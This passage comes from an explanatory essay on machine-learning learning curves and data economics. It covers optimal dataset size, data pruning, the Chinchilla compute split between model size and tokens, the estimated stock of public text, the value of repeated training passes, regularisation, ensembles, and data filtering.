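The formula treats all errors as equally serious. If a missed tumour does more harm than a false alarm, the analyst should weight each error by its harm and fit the curve to the weighted total. The formula also assumes that every small improvement has some value. If a regulator requires 90% accuracy, a model with 10.9% error is worth nothing, and the team needs the full 27,900 examples to reach the target.

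The price of an example may rise once the nearest hospital runs out of suitable patients, or fall as annotators gain experience. If the cost of training computation grows in proportion to n, its cost per example can be added to k. A fixed set-up cost leaves n* unchanged but may make the project not worth starting. Collecting data also takes time, during which the old system keeps making errors and early examples may go out of date.

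b and c are estimates, which is another reason to collect data in rounds. Before each round, the team compares the price of the next batch with V times the predicted fall in error. In the example, going from 5,700 to 11,400 examples costs $5,700 and saves $9,100, so it is worthwhile. Doubling again would not be, because it would cost $11,400 and save $6,900.

### Other ways to lower the curve

More data moves a project along its learning curve, while other improvements change the curve itself. The table shows what three of these other improvements would be worth to the example project, with the best n for each new curve.

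| Change | Best n | Error | Total cost | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11,400 | 10.9% | $120,000 | |
| Asymptote falls from 8% to 7% | 11,400 | 9.9% | $110,000 | $10,000 |
| Scale falls by half | 7,000 | 9.7% | $104,400 | $15,600 |
| Exponent rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | 7,100 | 9.4% | $101,300 | $18,700 |

The usual methods affect different parameters.

| Method | Asymptote | Scale | Exponent |
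|---|---|---|---|
| Removing random mistakes from training labels | Little change | Falls | Usually unchanged |
| Removing consistent mistakes from training labels | Falls | May change | Usually unchanged |
| Adding informative features | Falls | May rise, as there is more to learn | May change |
| Pretraining on related data | May fall | Falls, often greatly | May change |
| Labelling the most informative examples | Usually unchanged | Falls | Rises only in special cases |
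| Pruning examples already collected | Usually unchanged | Falls if the ranking is good | Rises only in special cases |

Better labels usually cost more. If the example project paid two annotators per case, k would double and the lowest achievable total would rise by about $8,800. The second annotator would be worth the money only if the extra labels lowered the asymptote by more than 0.9 percentage points or the scale by more than 24%. Spending the same money on twice as many single-labelled cases would remove 24% of the excess error.

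New features can raise accuracy further than any number of extra examples could, as the questions about intentions did in the Dutch birth study. Pretraining mostly reduces the number of labelled examples needed, as the medical networks did for chest X-rays.

Active learning and pruning both favour informative examples, but only active learning reduces the number of cases that people have to label. Pruning discards examples from an existing collection, which saves training computation but not the money already spent on labels.

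### Can pruning beat a power law?

In *Beyond neural scaling laws*, Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022) claimed that pruning the training set can turn a power law into an exponential. In their theory, a student perceptron learns from examples labelled by a teacher perceptron. An example is hard if it lies close to the teacher's boundary between the classes. With randomly chosen examples, the error falls in inverse proportion to their number (an exponent of 1), because new examples increasingly repeat information from earlier ones.

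Keeping a fixed share of the hardest examples helps only at first. The error initially falls exponentially with the number kept, then returns to the old exponent. Keeping a smaller and smaller share as the pool grows makes the fall at least exponential throughout. This result has three conditions:

- The pool must be large. In a small pool, keeping the easiest examples works better, because the student has not yet learned the basics.
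- Pruning must become harsher as the pool grows.
- The ranking must be nearly perfect. If the direction used for ranking is 10 degrees away from the teacher's, keeping less than 24% of a large pool brings no further gain. At 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

The last condition is hard to meet, because a perfect ranking in this theory uses the teacher's boundary, which is what the student is trying to learn. The exponential also describes error as a function of the number of examples kept, not the number collected, so error does not fall exponentially with spending when a project pays to label the whole pool.

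In experiments on three image collections, Sorscher and colleagues found that with pruning, error fell faster than a power law over the range they tested. But most existing methods of ranking images did poorly on ImageNet, and even with the best, they could discard only about 20% of the images without losing accuracy. The methods also tended to discard too much of some classes, so the researchers had to rebalance what remained. Pruning worked better for fine-tuning, where a network pretrained on a large image collection did as well with a well-chosen 10% of CIFAR-10 as with all of it.

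They also introduced a ranking that needs no labels. It groups images by their features in a pretrained network and treats those far from every group's centre as hard. It did about as well as the best label-based ranking until they had removed 20% to 30% of ImageNet. A project could use such a ranking before labelling, to save money as well as computation.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that methods which score examples one by one fail when they keep 30% or less of the data, the range where pruning would have to work to beat a power law. *Why Less is More (Sometimes)* (2025) derives conditions under which training on a small selected set beats training on the full one, and confirms its predictions on ImageNet.

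Dohmatob (2026), in *Hard Way, The Only Way*, analysed a linear classifier trained with squared error on examples from a pool of P, each with N measurements. Training on the whole pool gives an error proportional to (N/P)^(1/2). If the examples are ranked perfectly by difficulty, training on only the hardest 2N gives an error proportional to N/P. For 40 measurements, the best choice is the 80 hardest examples, however large the pool. A pool ten times larger cuts the error to about 32% of its previous value when training on the whole pool, and to 10% when training on only the hardest 2N.

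P here counts the whole pool, so the curve for collected data is still a power law, but a steeper one. No method can improve on the exponent of 1 in this setting. Pruning helps because it compensates for squared error being poorly suited to classification. Dohmatob also confirms that it is best to keep the easiest examples when data are scarce, and that it can be best to keep everything when the ranking is poor.

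### Dividing computation between model and text

A language model's training text already contains the correct answers, so the main expense is usually computation instead of labels. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about C = 6·N·D arithmetic operations. If C is fixed, a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens.

The Chinchilla formula, L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β, gives the best split. Making the model 1% larger lowers the model term by about α% of its value. It also means about 1% fewer tokens, which raises the data term by about β% of its value. The loss is lowest when these changes cancel:

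α·A/N^α = β·B/D^β

If the two exponents are equal, the two terms are also equal, and the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same for every budget. Model size and data then both grow as the square root of computation. This is nearly true for the refitted Chinchilla exponents, 0.35 and 0.37. Liu and Gore derive the same split from exponents of one-third, which make the excess loss fall as C^(-1/6). Halving the excess loss would then take 64 times as much computation, with a model eight times as large trained on eight times as much text.

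The Chinchilla paper's ratio is about 20 training tokens per parameter. At that ratio, a budget of 10^21 operations would be enough to train a model with 2.9 billion parameters on 58 billion tokens. With a budget 100 times as large, both numbers would be ten times as large.

Developers often deliberately train a smaller model on more text than this ratio recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run once trained. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3 was trained on about ten times the recommended amount.

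### The stock of text

Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the usable stock of public human-written text is about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion, after accounting for quality and some repetition. They expect language models to exhaust this stock between 2026 and 2032. At the Chinchilla ratio, it would be enough for a training run of about 5·10^28 operations.

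Such forecasts are sensitive to assumptions. In 2022, the same group predicted that high-quality text would run out by 2024. They later raised their estimate because carefully filtered web pages proved as useful as books and scientific papers, and because models can train on the same text more than once.

*Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) cites estimates that web text grows by 3% a year while the computation spent on pretraining grows fourfold. Under the square-root rule, four times the computation calls for twice as much text every year.

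### Repeated passes

A common rule for repeating text comes from a 2023 study by Muennighoff and colleagues. According to *Scaling Laws for Mixture Pretraining Under Data Constraints* (2026), repeating text for up to about four passes is almost as good as using new text, gains continue until about 16 passes, and they end at about 40. The formula from Muennighoff and colleagues replaces D with an effective amount of data. Each further pass adds exponentially less to this amount, so it has a ceiling (*Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, 2026).

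Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. For each model size, they trained models for one pass over different amounts of fresh text, then found which amount gave the same loss as training on repeated text. Suppose four passes over 1 billion tokens give the same loss as one pass over 3.4 billion fresh tokens. The 3 billion repeated tokens have replaced 2.4 billion fresh ones, so each is worth 0.8 of a fresh token.

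In their experiments, a token in the second pass was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a fresh one. After that, the value depended on the total number of training tokens per parameter, repeats included. Over eight passes, repeated tokens were worth nothing on average at 5 tokens per parameter but about 0.65 at 300. The number of passes at which repeated tokens are worth half as much as fresh ones is roughly

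2.7·(tokens per parameter)^0.24

or about 5.5 at 20 tokens per parameter and 10.6 at 300.

Chai and Xiong also compared repeated and fresh text over the same number of training steps. Runs on repeated text had a higher loss, and the gap grew almost in proportion to the number of extra passes divided by the number of unique tokens per parameter. At least for small datasets, this counts against the claim that training is limited by the number of steps rather than the amount of unique text.

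A larger model trained on the same text has fewer unique tokens per parameter, so it tolerates less repetition. With 1 billion unique tokens, the best number of passes fell from about 15 for a model with 127 million parameters to 4 for one with 2 billion. With half a billion tokens, the lowest predicted loss was at 164 million parameters and 5.3 passes. Beyond that point, using extra computation for more parameters or more passes made the model worse.

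Training on one portion of the text several times before moving to the next was much worse than going through all of the text repeatedly.

Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, agree that larger models benefit less from repetition, but disagree about the effect of tokens per parameter. They find that repeated tokens lose value as this ratio rises, and that the four-pass rule holds only for models of about 3 billion parameters near the Chinchilla ratio. At the Chinchilla ratio, their fitted formula implies that unlimited repetition could add at most about four times the original text for a model with 600 million parameters, and about twice the original text for a model with 3 billion.

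Chai and Xiong measured their values directly, while Qin and colleagues calculated theirs from a fitted formula. In that calculation, a tiny misfit in loss can produce a large difference in equivalent data. When Chai and Xiong also calculated values from a formula fitted to their own runs, the trend they had measured disappeared, so their direct measurements are better evidence on this point. However, they used one training recipe throughout, while Qin and colleagues tuned the learning rate and regularisation, which may also have contributed to the disagreement.

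### Regularisation and ensembles

Kim and colleagues asked how low the loss could go with a fixed amount of text and no limit on computation. They used 200 million tokens of web text. With standard settings, too many passes over the text or too many parameters made the model overfit, and a model with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million. The best loss was 3.75.

They then tuned weight decay, a form of regularisation that keeps shrinking the network's weights during training. The best setting for the largest models was about 30 times the usual one. Larger models now always did better, and the loss followed

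loss = 3.43 + 0.05/N^1.02

with N in billions of parameters. The asymptote, 3.43, estimates the loss of an unlimited model trained this way. The finding also limits the advice from fixed-recipe experiments, because the point at which extra computation starts to hurt depends on the regularisation.

The loss fell further with an ensemble, which averages the next-token scores of several models trained separately on the same text with different random seeds. An ensemble of three models with 300 million parameters each reached a lower loss than the estimated limit for a single model of any size. Ensembles worked best when each model trained for more passes over the text with less weight decay, so that each overfitted slightly in its own way. The estimated loss was 3.17 if both the size and the number of models could grow without limit.

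Kim and colleagues express these gains as data efficiency, meaning how many times as much text the standard recipe would need to reach the same loss.

| Method | Best models actually trained | Estimated limit |
|---|---|---|
| Strong regularisation | 2.09 times | 2.29 times |
| Regularisation and ensembles | 3.75 times | 5.17 times |

The middle column is firmer evidence, because 5.17 comes from extrapolating first to infinitely many models and then to infinitely large ones. Even reaching 3.75 took five models with 1.4 billion parameters each. Together they have 700 times as many parameters as the Chinchilla ratio suggests for this much text.

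They repeated the work with 400 million, 800 million and 1.6 billion tokens and fitted a learning curve for each method. The exponents were all 0.23 to 0.24 and the asymptotes 1.89 to 1.96. Regularisation and ensembles seem to lower the scale parameter, by about a third in the best case, without changing the exponent or the asymptote. If so, the gain in data efficiency would be the same at any training-set size. But each curve has three parameters fitted to only four points, and most of those points are themselves extrapolated.

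A single smaller model can keep most of an ensemble's benefit. The researchers trained a new 300-million-parameter model on the original text and on text generated by an ensemble of eight models. It kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement over the best single model of that size.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports a further, smaller gain from also training on copies of the text with random words hidden. In models already trained with strong weight decay, this helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. The paper also finds that the Chinchilla formula fits badly when data are limited. The formula implies that extra text lowers the loss equally for all model sizes, but larger models gained more.

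Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026), in *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, had another model write 32 rephrased versions of each document. This helped as much as having 1.48 times as much text, or 1.64 times when they joined all versions of a document into one long text. Splitting each document and inserting explanations between the parts raised the figure to 1.80. These gains added to those from ensembles. But the model that wrote the additions, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, was trained on far more than 200 million tokens, so the method partly brings in knowledge from other text.

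Synthetic data without such a source seem less useful. *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026) examined training first on synthetic data. This can help when natural text is scarce and there is computation to spare, but spending the same computation on natural text works at least as well.

### Filtering when text is scarce

Filtering leaves less text but of higher quality, so its value depends on whether computation or text is the limit. When computation is the limit, better text helps considerably. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public datasets and methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 operations, better datasets reduced the computation needed for a given benchmark score by a factor of 12.0, while better model designs and training methods reduced it by a factor of 3.7.

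The best filter keeps more of the data as the computing budget grows. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found that keeping only the top 3% of documents worked best for small budgets, while lighter filtering worked better for larger ones. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) compared an unfiltered sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, with five filtered versions. For models with at least 330 million parameters, the unfiltered text eventually gave a lower loss than all five. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better on most of the filtered versions.

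The comparison puts strict filters at a disadvantage, since the strictest left only about 14 million tokens to repeat. To check larger scales, Mohri and colleagues varied the sample up to 10 billion tokens. They predict that on a full archive of 240 trillion tokens, raw text would start to outperform text from one standard filter at about 10^30 operations. That is 20 times the compute at which Chinchilla-style training would use up the estimated stock of text, so filtering should remain worthwhile for some time.

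### What small exponents mean for the supply

Suppose a model has trained on 10 trillion tokens. The table shows how much text it would take in total to shrink the data term of its loss, for three published exponents.

| Exponent | Source | To halve the data term | To cut it to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | Refitted Chinchilla runs | 65 trillion tokens | 5,000 trillion |
| 0.24 | Fixed text with unlimited computation | 180 trillion | 147,000 trillion |
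| 0.14 | Word statistics of Wikipedia | 1,400 trillion | over 100 million trillion |

A stock of 300 trillion tokens would be enough to halve the data term under the first two exponents but not the third, and it would not be enough to cut the term to a tenth under any of them. If data efficiency improved fivefold, a cut to a tenth would take about 1,000 trillion tokens under an exponent of 0.37, which is the top of the estimated range, but it would still take about 28,000 trillion under 0.24. However, the evidence for a fivefold gain comes from datasets of at most 1.6 billion tokens, thousands of times smaller than the 10 trillion assumed here.
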